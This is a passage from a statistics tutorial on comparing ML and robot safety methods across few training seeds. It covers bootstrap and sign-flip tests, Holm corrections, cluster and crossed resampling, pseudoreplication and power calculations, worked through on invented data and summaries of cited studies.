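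With this much data, the choice of test hardly matters. Graham and colleagues compared 66 pairs of Spanish-to-English translation systems using four scores. At the 5% level, the common bootstrap test, the shifted version and a randomization test agreed on every pair.

In all these studies, the systems had already been trained and the researchers resampled test items. Robotics researchers who resample 1,000 matched episodes of two fixed policies are in much the same position. If they resample five training runs, they can't rely on the same evidence. In a footnote reproduced in O'Connor's *Statistical Testing in NLP (II)* (2018), Berg-Kirkpatrick and colleagues note that the bootstrap distribution is symmetric for large test sets but may not be for small ones.

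### When every difference has the same sign

Suppose the researchers in the invented comparison had stopped after three seeds, with differences of −4, −2 and −6. Each replicate is an average of values from this list, so it must lie between −6 and −2 and cannot reach zero. The common version of the test therefore gives p = 0.

The same argument applies to any number of runs. A replicate mean or median always lies between the smallest and largest observed differences, so if all the differences are negative, every replicate is negative too. This holds however small the differences are, so three improvements of a tenth of a point would also give p = 0.

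The shifted version also fails here because it would need an unshifted replicate of −8 or lower, and the lowest possible is −6. Some programs avoid printing zero by adding one to both the count and the number of resamples. With 10,000 resamples, they would report 0.0001, which is just as misleading. The next two seeds in the invented data gave differences of −1 and +2.

If all the paired differences have the same sign, every resample falls on the same side of zero and the result counts as significant. When a method has no effect and each difference is equally likely to be positive or negative, this happens in 25% of experiments with three seeds and 6.25% with five. These cases alone push a two-sided test above its intended 5% error rate. With three seeds, they are the only false positives, because any set with mixed signs leaves at least one resample in 27 on the wrong side of zero, which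 is more than the 2.5% allowed on each side. With five seeds, some sets with mixed signs also count as significant. For normally distributed differences, the total error rate with five seeds is about 15%, matching the percentile interval's coverage of about 85%.

### The sign-flip test

If the safety method changes nothing, it doesn't matter which run in a pair is labeled "safety method". Swapping the two labels reverses the sign of the difference, so seed 1 could just as easily have given +4 as −4. The sign-flip test goes through every combination of signs and counts those whose mean difference is at least as extreme as the observed one.

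Five differences have 2⁵ = 32 combinations. The observed differences add up to −11, and four combinations have a sum of −11 or lower:

- all five differences negative, with a sum of −15
- only seed 4 positive, with a sum of −13
- only seed 2 positive, with a sum of −11
- only seed 5 positive, which is the observed result

The one-sided p-value is 4/32 = 0.125. Another four combinations have a sum of +11 or higher, so the two-sided p-value is 0.25. Here are the results of several tests on the same data, using doubled one-sided values for the common bootstrap test:

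| Test | One-sided p-value | Two-sided p-value |
|---|---|---|
| Bootstrap, replicates past zero | 0.045 | 0.090 |
| Bootstrap, differences shifted to mean zero | 0.040 | 0.085 |
| Paired t-test | 0.090 | 0.180 |
| Sign-flip test | 0.125 | 0.250 |
| Unpaired permutation test | 0.278 | 0.556 |

The bootstrap and sign-flip results differ partly because the bootstrap measures the spread of the differences around their own mean, while the sign-flip test measures their spread around zero, which is larger. The replicate means therefore have a standard deviation of 1.21 points in the bootstrap and 1.56 in the sign-flip test, which puts the observed mean 1.8 and 1.4 standard deviations from zero, respectively.

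The rest of the gap comes from the small number of sign combinations. The one-sided p-value can change only in steps of 1/32, and two combinations tie at −11. The test has to count both in full to keep its guarantee. The bootstrap's 3,125 resamples allow a more finely graded p-value, but they all come from the same five differences.

If the null hypothesis is true, the test gives a p-value of 0.05 or less in at most 5% of experiments, even with very few runs. This guarantee requires the distribution of the differences to be symmetric around zero under the null hypothesis, but it doesn't have to be normal. The distribution is symmetric if the method changes nothing and the two runs in a pair are interchangeable, but it may not be if the method changes the results without changing their average.

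Suppose a safety method lowers the violation rate by 2 points in 90% of runs and raises it by 18 points in the other 10%, so its average effect is zero. With six seeds, there is a 53% chance that every run shows an improvement, in which case the sign-flip test gives a two-sided p-value of 0.031. The researchers could then correctly conclude that the method has an effect, but not that it lowers the average violation rate.

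Mao, Yu and colleagues (2026) report a result this lopsided in *Probe with Participation Trophies*. They trained two versions of a language model, saved at different stages of its development, in 16 matched pairs of runs. The runs in each pair had the same training responses, random rewards and starting values for the weights being trained. In one setting, the later version improved by 4.5 percentage points on average and the earlier one by 0.6. But the later version's best run improved by 66.5 points, so its other 15 runs must have averaged only about 0.4. Sixteen pairs are enough for a sign-flip test, but when one run dominates the average, they give a poor estimate of its true value.

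Researchers can test a claim about the median paired difference with the sign test, which counts only how many differences are positive or negative and does not assume symmetry. Four negative differences out of five give a two-sided p-value of 12/32 = 0.375.

### The smallest possible p-values

A sign-flip test of n pairs gives its smallest p-value when all the differences have the same sign. Of the 2ⁿ possible sign assignments, only the observed one and the one with every sign reversed are then as extreme as the observed result, so the two-sided p-value is 2/2ⁿ.

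If the runs are not paired, researchers can use a permutation test. It pools the results, splits them into two groups in every possible way, and counts the splits that give a difference at least as large as the observed one. The p-value is smallest when every run of one method beats every run of the other.

| Runs per method | Sign combinations | Smallest two-sided p, sign-flip | Ways to form two groups | Smallest two-sided p, unpaired permutation |
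|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 8 | 0.25 | 20 | 0.10 |
| 4 | 16 | 0.125 | 70 | 0.029 |
| 5 | 32 | 0.0625 | 252 | 0.008 |
| 6 | 64 | 0.031 | 924 | 0.002 |
| 8 | 256 | 0.008 | 12,870 | 0.0002 |

With three runs per method, neither test can produce a significant two-sided result at the 5% level. With five, only the unpaired test can.

The unpaired test can reach a smaller p-value than the paired test, but it is not always more sensitive. In the invented data, 140 of the 252 divisions give a difference of at least 2.2 points, so the p-value is 0.56. The two bad runs, at 28% and 30%, cause most of the variation, and the average difference depends mainly on which groups they are in. Pairing puts them in the same row, where they nearly cancel.

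A t-test has no such lower limit because it assumes that the differences are normally distributed, an assumption that three runs are too few to confirm. For the first three seeds, it gives a two-sided p-value of 0.074, and more consistent differences would give a lower value.

### A rule that cannot reject at three seeds

*When +1% Is Not Enough* (Du, 2025) proposes a strict rule for judging small improvements in machine learning. Researchers train both methods with the same seeds and compute the paired differences. They may claim a significant improvement only if the 95% BCa bootstrap interval lies entirely above zero and the two-sided sign-flip p-value is below 0.05.

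Du tested the rule on two image-classification datasets and one dataset of news headlines, using three seeds. The new methods were small changes to training, such as label smoothing, which makes the training labels less absolute. Across six comparisons, the average accuracy gain ranged from 0.64 to 1.82 percentage points. The BCa interval was above zero in five of them, but the sign-flip p-values ranged from 0.24 to 0.50, so no gain could be called significant under the rule.

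With three pairs, the test could not have reached significance even if every run had improved by 50 points. At least two of the eight sign combinations are always as extreme as the observed result, so the exact p-value is at least 0.25. Du's values of 0.24 fall below this minimum because the program draws combinations at random instead of listing all eight.

Du acknowledges that the small number of differences causes this strictness, and defends it as a guard against exaggerated claims. It does prevent false claims, but with three seeds it does so by rejecting every claim, whatever the results. Du also writes that with five or more seeds the rule can detect moderate effects with reasonable power. But with exactly five seeds, the lowest possible sign-flip p-value is 0.0625, so the rule still rejects every claim. It can accept a claim only with six or more seeds, and with six, all the differences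 must be positive.

The study also reports that unpaired t-tests gave p-values of 0.03 and 0.003 for the two changes to the headline classifier, and calls such tests optimistic. However, Du chose those changes because they were expected to raise accuracy by about half a point to a point, so the t-tests may have detected real improvements that the stricter rule could not.

To check for false positives, Du compared each baseline with a copy of itself that used the same code and seeds. Both produced the same accuracy, so every difference was zero, the interval ran from zero to zero, and the p-value was 1. This confirms that the training program is repeatable, but it does not measure how often the rule mistakes random variation for an improvement, because the comparison contained no random variation.

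A proper check would compare runs of the same method with different seeds. Researchers could train the baseline twelve times, arrange the runs in six arbitrary pairs, apply the rule, and repeat the whole procedure many times. The false-positive rate is the share of repetitions with a significant result. This is practical for small models. For robot policies that take a lot of compute to train, researchers can simulate the violation rates instead.

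### One-sided tests

A one-sided test is valid if the researchers choose the direction before they see the results. If they instead test in whichever direction the results point, they have two chances to find an effect, and a nominal 5% test has a false positive rate of up to 10%.

*Contrastive Decoding for Synthetic Data Generation in Low-Resource Language Modeling* (2025) compares two ways of generating training text for small language models and reports one-sided p-values "in the direction of the observed effect". One method's advantage on EWoK, a test of world knowledge, has a single star, meaning a p-value between 0.01 and 0.05, so the two-sided value could be as high as 0.10. The paper also calculates two-sided 95% intervals, which apply the stricter standard. All these calculations resample the test questions and keep the ten training seeds fixed.

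Mixing one-sided and two-sided results can also distort a comparison between tests. An often-cited earlier study concluded that the bootstrap found differences between translation systems too readily. Graham and colleagues noticed that the study's published bootstrap algorithm was effectively one-sided, while its randomization test was two-sided. Once they doubled the bootstrap p-values, the two tests gave very similar results.

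Choosing a test's direction in advance can matter when there are few seeds. Mahmood, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Longer Records, Broader Invariance*, found that a way of training models on long records of people's behaviour made the models lose information about recent changes. They then specified a test for a second dataset, with 199 participants, and the effect appeared in all five training seeds. If each seed were equally likely to go either way, the probability of all five going in the predicted direction would be 1/32, or 0.031, and the probability of all five agreeing in either direction would be 0.0625.

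A two-sided test is usually better for safety methods. Developers need to know if a method raises the violation rate, and a one-sided test for improvement cannot distinguish a harmful method from one that has no effect.

### Several comparisons at once

A robotics paper may compare a safety method with several baselines on several tasks. If the method has no effect in any of m independent comparisons, the chance of at least one significant result at the 5% level is

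1 − 0.95ᵐ

This is 26% for six comparisons and 64% for twenty.

The Holm correction, which Sture Holm published in 1979, keeps the chance of any false positive at 5% or less, even if the comparisons are related. Researchers sort the p-values from m comparisons from lowest to highest. They compare the lowest with 0.05/m, the next with 0.05/(m − 1), and so on, and stop at the first that exceeds its threshold. Suppose a safety method has p-values of 0.012, 0.030 and 0.040 for a speed limit, a boundary and a collision constraint. The thresholds are 0.017, 0.025 and 0.05. The speed limit result is significant, but the boundary result is not, so the collision result is not significant either, even though 0.040 is below its threshold.

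With few seeds, a correction for multiple comparisons can make significance impossible. In *Learning Which Evidence-Seeking Decisions Matter*, Meng, Sun and colleagues (2026) trained language agents to find evidence for their answers. They used eight paired seeds, exact sign-flip tests and a Holm correction across six main comparisons. For any comparison to be significant, the lowest p-value had to be at most 0.05/6 = 0.0083. The smallest possible two-sided p-value with eight seeds is 2/256 = 0.0078, just under this limit. With seven seeds it would have been 2/128 = 0.016, and none of the six comparisons could have been significant.

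Four of these comparisons covered complete training runs, in which the new method beat two baselines by 3.86 to 5.80 percentage points on two question-answering tasks. For all four to pass the correction, the new method would have had to win with every seed in at least three of them. The other two comparisons measured the effect of a single training update. Their average advantages were 0.12 and 0.36 points, and both 95% intervals included zero. Meng and colleagues report that these effects were too small to detect with eight seeds.

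A two-sided sign-flip test with a Holm correction can produce a significant result only if 2/2ⁿ is at most 0.05/m, where n is the number of seeds and m is the number of comparisons. This requires at least six seeds for one comparison, eight seeds for six comparisons and ten seeds for twenty. Researchers who can't run more seeds can choose one main comparison before the experiment, test it at the full 5% level, and present the others as exploratory.

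## Resampling seeds and episodes together, and the error of pooling resamples

The bootstrap and sign-flip tests used five paired differences from the invented dataset, one per training seed. Each difference summarises 2,000 test episodes, and a bootstrap can redraw the seeds, the episodes or both. On these data, the safety method's advantage looks reliable if we redraw only the episodes, but not if we redraw the seeds.

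### Four ways to resample

In all four schemes below, drawing a training seed means taking both policies trained with it. Each resample gives five paired differences, and their mean is one replicate.

- Episodes only: keep all ten policies. For each policy, draw 1,000 of its recorded episodes with replacement and recompute its violation rate.
- Runs only: draw five training seeds with replacement, and keep the violation rates as measured.
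- Hierarchical: draw five training seeds with replacement, then draw 1,000 episodes with replacement for each policy selected. If a training seed comes up twice, draw new episodes for it each time.
- Crossed: draw five training seeds with replacement and, independently, one list of 1,000 evaluation seeds. Score every selected policy on that same list.

The episodes-only scheme shows how precisely the tests measured these ten policies. The runs-only and hierarchical schemes estimate how much the mean difference might change if someone trained and tested new policies. The crossed scheme estimates how much the difference might change if the new policies were also tested on a new set of situations, shared by all of them.

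The runs-only scheme is a cluster bootstrap. A cluster is a group of observations that share a source of variation, such as the episodes of one policy, and drawing a cluster includes all its observations. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026), a study of language models, states the rule as "We resample the cluster and never the row", because resampling related rows separately understates the variance. Some of its results were saved only as an overall rate across 670 answers, so resampling by prompt was impossible. For these, the paper uses a Wilson interval with a sample size of 52, the number of prompts.

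Whether to redraw the clusters depends on how the researchers obtained them. In the school example in *Bootstrapping Clustered Data in R using lmeresampler* (2021), researchers who chose schools at random and observed every student should redraw whole schools, while those who sampled students within fixed schools should redraw only students. *The wild bootstrap for multilevel models* (2015) recommends redrawing people with all their measurements when each person was measured repeatedly, but redrawing only the people within each country when the clusters are countries. Trained policies are fixed clusters for a company that will install those same policies, but a sample for a developer who will train new ones.

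Researchers also have to decide how much weight to give each cluster. *Application of the hierarchical bootstrap to multi-level data in neuroscience* (2020) discusses whether data from a songbird that sang much less than the others should carry less weight in every resample. The same problem arises when one robot policy gets 100 physical trials and another gets 20. The answer depends on the hypothesis. For a claim about the training method, each run should normally count equally.

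### The invented dataset under each scheme

The table assumes that episode outcomes are independent given the policy, even when two policies share an evaluation seed. The standard error is the standard deviation of the replicates.

| What the bootstrap redraws | Standard error (points) | 95% percentile interval (points) | Excludes zero? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Episodes only | 0.67 | −3.5 to −0.9 | Yes |
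| Runs only | 1.21 | −4.4 to +0.2 | No |
| Runs, then episodes (hierarchical) | 1.39 | −4.8 to +0.6 | No |
| Runs and shared episodes (crossed) | 1.51 | −5.0 to +0.9 | No |

The first row covers only testing noise, because every resample uses the same ten policies.

The hierarchical interval is wider than the runs-only interval because it counts some of the episode noise twice. Each paired difference comes from a finite number of episodes, so the variance of the five differences in the bootstrap, 7.36 squared points, already includes episode noise. Redrawing episodes within each run adds this noise again, at an average of 2.27 squared points per difference. The variance of the replicate means is therefore (7.36 + 2.27)/5 = 1.93, which gives a standard error of 1.39. Without redrawing episodes, the variance is 7.36/5 = 1.47 and the standard error is 1.21.

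Anglin describes the hierarchical form as more conservative than the clustered one. The difference depends on the amount of testing. If all the policies were equally safe, so that the measured differences were only testing noise, the hierarchical variance would be nearly twice the correct value with many runs. With unlimited testing, the second draw would add no variance.

In the invented data, the extra noise happens to offset the bootstrap's underestimate of the variance with five runs, so the hierarchical standard error of 1.39 is close to the usual 1.36. Testing each run on more episodes would remove the extra noise but not the underestimate, so the hierarchical bootstrap does not correct for having few runs.

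If the data contain no violations, none of the four schemes can produce one. For that case, Anglin proposes adding an invented cluster with one success and one failure before resampling. This needs care with robot policies, because an invented run with one violation in two episodes has a violation rate of 50%. If every run counts equally, that run would dominate an average with five real runs that had no violations.

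### When all policies share the test episodes

The hierarchical scheme draws episodes separately for each selected policy. This matches an experiment in which each policy faced different random situations, but many researchers test all their policies from the same starting states. If those states happen to favor the safety method, they make it look better than it is in every training run.

Suppose researchers train m pairs of policies and test them all on the same N starting states. The variance of the mean paired difference then has three parts:

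B/m + S/N + E/(mN)

Here B is the variance across training seeds of the true paired difference. S is the variance across starting states of the safety method's average effect, and E is the variance of everything specific to one training seed in one starting state, including chance. S measures how much more the safety method helps in some states than in others, so a state that is equally hard for both methods does not contribute to it.

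The runs-only bootstrap estimates the first and third parts but omits S/N, since every run used the same states. The hierarchical bootstrap draws a different set of states for each run, so the effect of an unusual set largely averages out over the runs. It therefore adds only S/(mN) instead of the required S/N.

If the safety method's effect varied between starting states with a standard deviation of 20 points, a test set of 50 states would add a standard error of 2.8 points, no matter how many policies the researchers trained. With 1,000 states, it would add only 0.6 points. The crossed form matters most when the test set is small, as with Reveron-Fonseca's 64 maps. It isn't needed if the claim concerns only the states in the test set.

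Owen's *The pigeonhole bootstrap* (2007) describes the crossed scheme as resampling a table. Here the rows would be training seeds and the columns would be starting states. Each resample draws rows and columns independently and uses the cells where they meet. *Regression Analysis of Proportion Outcomes with Random Effects* (2018) gives an example in which people respond to words. If a resample includes one person twice and one word three times, that person's response to that word counts six times.

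The crossed form can overstate the uncertainty. *Bootstrapping data arrays of arbitrary order* (2011) shows that if all the variation is specific to individual cells, the bootstrap variance is about three times too large. The same noise enters when the scheme redraws the rows, when it redraws the columns, and again through the combination of the two. This explains why the standard error rose to 1.51 in the last row of the table above, even though the outcomes were unrelated across policies. *Regression Analysis of Proportion Outcomes with Random Effects* cites a proof from 2000 that no resampling method gives the correct variance for crossed data in general.

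Some experiments combine the two forms. *Constructing Pareto Frontiers of Optimal Reasoning Termination Methods for Overthinking* (2026) tested six language models on the same questions and recorded several attempts at each. Every resample draws one set of questions for all six models, then draws 16 attempts separately for each model and question. Robotics researchers could do the same when every policy runs several times from each starting state. The study keeps its six models fixed, but robotics researchers would also have to redraw training runs to support a claim about a training method.

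### Replicates are not new data

Resampling the episodes for each training seed separately and then pooling the results can cause a serious error. Suppose an analyst draws 1,000 resamples of each seed's episodes in the invented dataset, calculates the paired difference for each resample, and runs a t-test on all 5,000 differences together.

The replicates have a mean of −2.2 and a standard deviation of about 3.10 points. The t-test divides the standard deviation by √5,000 to get a standard error of 0.044, so t is about −50. With 10,000 resamples per seed, the column has 50,000 values and t is about −159, even though no robot was tested again. A t-test on the five measured differences gives t = −1.6.

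The pooled t-test wrongly divides the standard deviation of the replicates by the square root of their number. For one training seed, that standard deviation already estimates the standard error. For seed 1 it is about 1.3 points, and drawing ten times as many resamples makes the estimate more stable without shrinking the standard error. The pooled t-test is a form of pseudoreplication in which the analyst can increase the sample size simply by drawing more resamples.

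Taking percentiles of the pooled column avoids the absurd t value but still doesn't give a confidence interval for the mean. The middle 95% of the column, from about −7.7 to +4.3 points, roughly describes where the measured difference for a single training seed might fall, with testing noise counted twice.

The valid alternative is to average over the training seeds within each resample. The analyst redraws the episodes for all ten policies, computes the five paired differences, and keeps only their mean. The percentiles of these means give the episodes-only interval, −3.5 to −0.9.

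*When Should a World Model Move?* (2026), a study of learned prediction models, uses this approach for part of its evaluation. It averages over three training seeds within each test episode, then resamples the episodes 10,000 times. It correctly limits its claim by describing the intervals as conditional on the fitted models.

One comparison by Mahmood and colleagues shows how much that limit can matter. Their method's advantage was 0.0037, with an interval from 0.0004 to 0.0075 when they averaged five training seeds before resampling households. When they redrew both households and seeds, the interval widened to between −0.0031 and 0.0128, and they reported no effect. They estimate that ignoring the seeds narrows their intervals by roughly a fifth, but here it narrowed the interval by more than half. They call the second scheme hierarchical, although drawing households and seeds separately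 is closer to the crossed form, so readers need to know what the researchers redraw as well as the scheme's name.

### Clusters within the test conditions

Test episodes can form clusters even when the comparison involves no repeated training. *Persistent Profile-Guided Reset-Free Recovery Improves Final Gait Selection after Irreversible Leg Damage* (Kim, 2026) tests a way for a simulated six-legged robot to find a new gait after losing the use of a leg. The test set had 36 physical conditions, each a combination of damage type, affected leg, friction and time of damage. Kim ran three seeds in each condition, 108 tasks in total, and compared the new method with an older trial-and-error approach.

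Kim computed the main intervals by resampling the 108 tasks separately. Because seeds that share a physical condition may give related results, Kim then resampled the 36 conditions, keeping the three seeds in each together. The table shows the change in the share of tasks that ended with a very poor gait.

| Type of damage | Change (points) | Interval from tasks | Interval from conditions |
|---|---|---|---|
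| All types | −27.8 | −37.0 to −18.5 | −39.8 to −16.7 |
| Amputation | −22.2 | −38.9 to −5.6 | −47.2 to 0.0 |
| Fracture | −19.4 | −36.1 to −5.6 | −41.7 to 0.0 |

The overall reduction in failures and the improvement in average gait quality both hold under the stricter analysis. The separate results for amputation and fracture, each based on only 12 conditions, become borderline. Kim therefore says that the evidence for fewer failures is weaker for these two types of damage.

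In *When Delay Meets Drift*, Liu and Thapa Magar (2026) studied how camera movement and slow computation combine to make a robot unsafe. They ran one trained policy, π0.5, from the same 200 starting states under each of 20 combinations of camera angle and delay, for 4,000 episodes in total. They counted a violation when the robot moved an object unrelated to the task by more than 2 centimetres, or pressed too hard on something other than the target.

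With the normal camera view, a delay of 400 milliseconds raised the violation rate from 4.5% to 8.0%. With the camera rotated by 60 degrees, the same delay raised it from 21.5% to 58.5%. The delay added 33.5 percentage points more with the rotated camera than with the normal one. Resampling the starting states, with all 20 results for each state kept together, gives an interval of 25 to 43 points for this difference.

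The 200 starting states come from only ten tasks, so Liu and Thapa Magar also resampled whole tasks. The interval for the largest effect widened slightly, to 23–45 points. The interval for a 200-millisecond delay at the same angle nearly doubled in width, from 8–24 to 3–32 points. All six intervals that had been entirely above zero remained so. The interval for one small negative effect, −4 points at 30 degrees and 50 milliseconds, had excluded zero but now included it. Liu and Thapa Magar had already noted that one such result among 12 comparisons could easily be chance. The results are convincing for one policy on ten tasks, but the experiment includes no second training run.

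Singh (2026), in *Right Ranking, Wrong Scale*, measured the effect of resampling the wrong unit. Singh trained copies of a simulator that predicts the movements of a four-legged robot, using different seeds, and scored them on the same recorded trajectories. The correct intervals come from resampling whole trajectories and pooling the seeds within each resample. An earlier analysis had treated every combination of seed and trajectory as a separate observation, which made the intervals 1.42 times narrower on average and changed one of 16 verdicts.

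The size of this error depends on how closely the seeds agree. With three seeds per trajectory, the intervals would be √3 (about 1.73) times too narrow if the errors on each trajectory were identical across seeds. If those errors were unrelated, resampling the wrong unit would make no difference.

Even whole trajectories may not be the right unit to resample, because several can come from the same recording. Singh compared training the simulator on its own successive predictions with training it only on the next recorded step. For predictions one step ahead, an interval based on 300 short segments favoured next-step training and excluded zero. But the segments came from only ten recordings. Six of those favoured next-step training, and a sign-flip test over the recordings gave p = 0.20, so Singh treats the result as unresolved for whole recordings. For predictions 368 steps ahead, training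 on the simulator's own predictions did better in all ten recordings (p = 0.002).

### Several policies on the same episodes

*CriticHack* uses the crossed bootstrap to study robot policies trained on scores from Robometer, a model that rates a robot's success from video. The robot was instructed to open the middle drawer, and an episode counted as a wrong-object failure if the robot opened the upper drawer and failed the task. The researchers fine-tuned five policies with Robometer's scores and five with the simulator's own measure of task completion, then tested all ten on the same 512 evaluation seeds.

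Each resample drew training runs separately for the two rewards, because the runs were not paired, but used the same draw of evaluation seeds for both. Training with Robometer led to 9.2 ± 3.8 percentage points more wrong-object failures, so the interval excludes zero. The result also held in an exact permutation test that counted each training run as one observation, which gave p = 0.008, the smallest two-sided value possible with five runs per reward. With three more runs per reward, the difference was 8.3 ± 3.3 points and p fell to 0.0002.

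The evidence from the physical robot is weaker. The researchers tested three policies for each reward, with 40 trials per policy, and found a difference of 14.2 points, with an interval from 4.2 to 25.0. They also computed this interval by resampling both runs and trials, but with only three runs per reward, a permutation test could not give a two-sided p-value below 0.10.

*TRACE* keeps its training runs fixed and resamples only the episodes. The method is a filter that slows a person-following robot when it estimates a high risk of collision. The researchers trained five policies and tested each with and without the filter on the same 1,380 episodes, which gives 6,900 pairs of outcomes. When the bootstrap draws an episode, it takes the paired outcomes of all five policies together rather than treating the pairs as independent. The paper describes the result as conditional on these training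 runs.

With distracting people nearby, the filter lowered the average collision rate from 13.78% to 9.83%, and the episode interval for the reduction excludes zero. The published summaries also allow a rough check with the training run as the unit, which is stricter. Across the five policies, the standard deviation of the collision rate was 1.31 points without the filter and 0.49 with it, so the standard deviation of the paired differences can be at most their sum, 1.80. Even in that worst case, a t interval over the runs would be about −6.2 to −1.7 points, which still excludes zero. The collision rate also fell for every policy.

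A smaller effect in the same study also proved unreliable, but for a different reason. When the instructions were ambiguous, a version of the filter adjusted for that setting appeared to lower the collision rate by 0.59 points, with an episode interval from −1.16 to −0.04. When the researchers repeated the comparison with the filtered and unfiltered policies running at the same time, the difference shrank to −0.06 points, with an interval from −0.65 to +0.51. The collision rate of an unchanged policy had shifted by up to 1.4 points between repeated tests. Resampling the original episodes could not reveal a shift that affected the whole round of testing.

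## How many training runs a comparison needs

The invented comparison used five training seeds, and its mean difference of −2.2 points could be due to chance. Either the safety method has little effect, or five pairs of runs were too few to detect a larger one. Before an experiment, researchers can estimate how likely they are to detect a difference of a given size, and choose the number of runs accordingly.

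### Power and effect size

The effect size is the true difference that researchers want to detect, here in percentage points. Some papers divide this difference by the standard deviation so that readers can compare effects measured on different scales. Power is the probability of a significant result if an effect of that size exists. The usual target is 80%, which leaves a 20% chance of a false negative.

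If n paired differences have a standard deviation of s, their mean has a standard error of s/√n. For a significant result in a two-sided test at the 5% level, the observed mean has to be at least 1.96 standard errors from zero. If the true effect δ were exactly that large, about half of all experiments would fall short. For 80% of them to succeed, δ has to be another 0.84 standard errors away:

δ = (1.96 + 0.84) × s/√n

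Solving for n gives the sample size:

n = 7.85 × s²/δ²

In the invented data, s² is 9.2 and δ is 2.2, so n is 14.9. This formula uses the normal distribution, and a t-test needs about two more pairs, or 17 in total. With five pairs, the power was only about 24%, so if the safety method does lower the violation rate by 2.2 points, about three in four such experiments would fail to detect it.

If the results of paired runs are uncorrelated, s² is the sum of the two methods' variances, 93.7 + 57.5 = 151.2, and the comparison needs about 245 runs per method.

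Both figures are rough, because five runs give a poor estimate of a standard deviation. If the differences are normally distributed, a 95% interval for s goes from 1.8 to 8.7 points, so the required number of pairs could be from 8 to about 125. The unpaired figure depends heavily on one bad seed, and would be about 14 runs per method instead of 245 without that seed (seed 5).

The target of 2.2 points also comes from the same five seeds. Krishnamachari recommends setting the target at the smallest improvement worth having, and using a pilot of about ten seeds only to estimate the standard deviation. Halving the target quadruples n, so the invented comparison would need about 62 pairs to detect an effect of 1.1 points. *What Broke & Why* gives similar figures for unpaired runs with a standard deviation of about 5 points: 16 runs per method to detect a 5-point gain, 44 for 3 points and 99 for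 2.

### One algorithm that looked like two

*How Many Random Seeds?* (Colas, Sigaud and Oudeyer, 2018) explains this calculation for reinforcement-learning researchers. Its first example compares what are presented as two algorithms on HalfCheetah, each trained with five seeds. Both are actually the same code, a standard implementation of an algorithm called DDPG. Welch's t-test, which allows the two groups to have different variances, still found a significant difference (p = 0.031), as did a bootstrap test, whose 95% interval for the difference in reward went from 259 to 1,564.

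To measure how often a test finds a difference that isn't there, Colas and colleagues drew two groups at random from 42 runs of a single algorithm, tested for a difference, and repeated this many times. With five runs per group, the bootstrap found a false difference about 10% of the time, and Welch's test slightly more than 5%.

They also compared two versions of DDPG that really did differ. A pilot with five seeds each gave average rewards of 3,523 and 4,905, but Welch's test was not significant (p = 0.10). They calculated that a test would miss a difference of this size 51% of the time with five runs per version and 19% with ten. With ten, both tests were significant. However, their calculation was for a one-sided test, while the p-value of 0.10 is two-sided. A two-sided test with ten runs per version would miss the difference about 30% of the time.

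A small pilot can also lead to a main experiment with far too few runs. In one example from Colas and colleagues, the correct sample size is 17 runs per algorithm, but a five-run pilot can easily underestimate the standard deviation by 40%, and the formula then gives only seven. With seven runs, the power would be about 48%. They therefore recommend at least 20 pilot runs per algorithm, and more runs in the main experiment than the formula gives.

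Few researchers can follow this advice. *AdaStop* (Mathieu, Della Vecchia and colleagues, 2023) surveyed papers from a leading machine-learning conference in 2022. Of 18 papers that used a common set of simulated robot tasks, 11 had three to five runs and three had more than ten.

### Twenty seeds on eight tasks

The CRAX benchmark runs fast enough for researchers to measure directly how much extra seeds help. Tomilin and colleagues trained eight methods on the easiest level of eight tasks with 20 seeds per combination, for a total of 1,280 training runs of 500 million steps each. Seven of the methods try to satisfy safety constraints, and the eighth, PPO, is a standard algorithm that ignores them.

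Averaged over the eight methods, the eight tasks, and both reward and safety cost, the half-width of the 95% confidence interval fell from about 90% of the mean at two seeds to 22% at five. On Spider Lift, in which a six-legged robot must walk without using two of its feet, the half-width was 382% of the mean at two seeds.

Tomilin and colleagues chose ten seeds for their main experiments because the intervals narrowed only slowly after five. This is a weak reason, since an interval's width is roughly proportional to one over the square root of the number of runs, and the narrowing therefore always slows, even when the interval is still wide. Ten seeds are enough only if the remaining uncertainty is small compared with the differences between methods.

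With ten seeds, the half-width was about 5% on the two easiest tasks but about 30% on Point Push, Spider Lift and Walker Pathway. By the square-root rule, getting from 30% to 5% would take 36 times as many runs, or 360 seeds. Doubling the number of seeds to 20 should have cut the half-width to about 21%, but it stayed at around 30% on the hardest tasks. Training occasionally fails altogether on these tasks, and the extra runs probably included more failures, which raised the estimated spread.

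Narrow intervals on most tasks therefore don't justify using few seeds on the hardest ones. The first three runs on Point Push happened to give similar results, so a researcher who added seeds only where early results differed would have skipped one of the tasks that most needed them.

A half-width of 30% can also leave it unclear whether a method is safe. If its average cost is 20, the interval goes from 14 to 26, which includes the benchmark's limit of 25. The experiments on the two harder levels also used ten seeds, although the 20-seed study covered only the easiest level.

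A better plan would set a minimum number of runs for every task and add more where results vary most. CRAX is fast enough to make this practical. A PPO run on Reacher Reach takes 13 minutes on one H100 GPU, so ten more seeds would take about two hours.

More seeds can't correct for poor tuning, though. On Point Push, changing one general training setting raised the reward of three safety methods from 25–34 to about 81, which put them ahead of a method that had been beating them.

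### Adding seeds until the result is significant

If five seeds give no significant result, researchers may be tempted to train a few more and test again. For example, *Procedural Adversarial Learning* (2026) compares a new training method with four baselines. In one noisy environment, there was no significant difference with five seeds, but with fifteen, the new method beat every baseline with p < 0.002.

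The paper's simulations suggest that the first test used too few seeds. If the baselines' worst-case results were 1.5 times as bad as the new method's, the test would have a power of 33% with five seeds, 69% with ten and 84% with fifteen. These figures are rough because the simulations resampled the original five seeds.

Researchers usually add seeds only when a result is not significant, so each extra test is another chance of a false positive. Suppose a method has no effect and the results are normally distributed with a known spread. Testing at the 5% level after 5, 10 and 15 runs gives a false positive in about 11% of experiments. Ten evenly spaced tests raise this to about 19%. With no limit on the number of runs, repeated testing is certain to produce a significant result eventually.

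Stopping when the result happens to look significant also exaggerates the effect. In the invented data, the common bootstrap test gives p = 0 after three seeds, when the mean difference is −4. With two more seeds, the mean difference shrinks to −2.2.

The simplest solution is to fix the number of tests in advance and divide the 5% significance level between them. If *Procedural Adversarial Learning* tested for a difference only at five and fifteen seeds, the threshold for each test is 0.025. Dividing that by the four baselines gives 0.00625. The p-values at fifteen seeds are well below this, so the differences remain significant.

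### Planned early stopping

A sequential test lets researchers check results during an experiment and stop early without raising the error rate. Mathieu and colleagues designed AdaStop, a sequential test for comparing training runs. Before starting, researchers choose a batch size and a maximum number of batches, K. After each batch, they run a permutation test on all the results so far, swapping results only within a batch. Each test gets an error allowance of 0.05/K. They stop when the difference is significant or they have run K batches.

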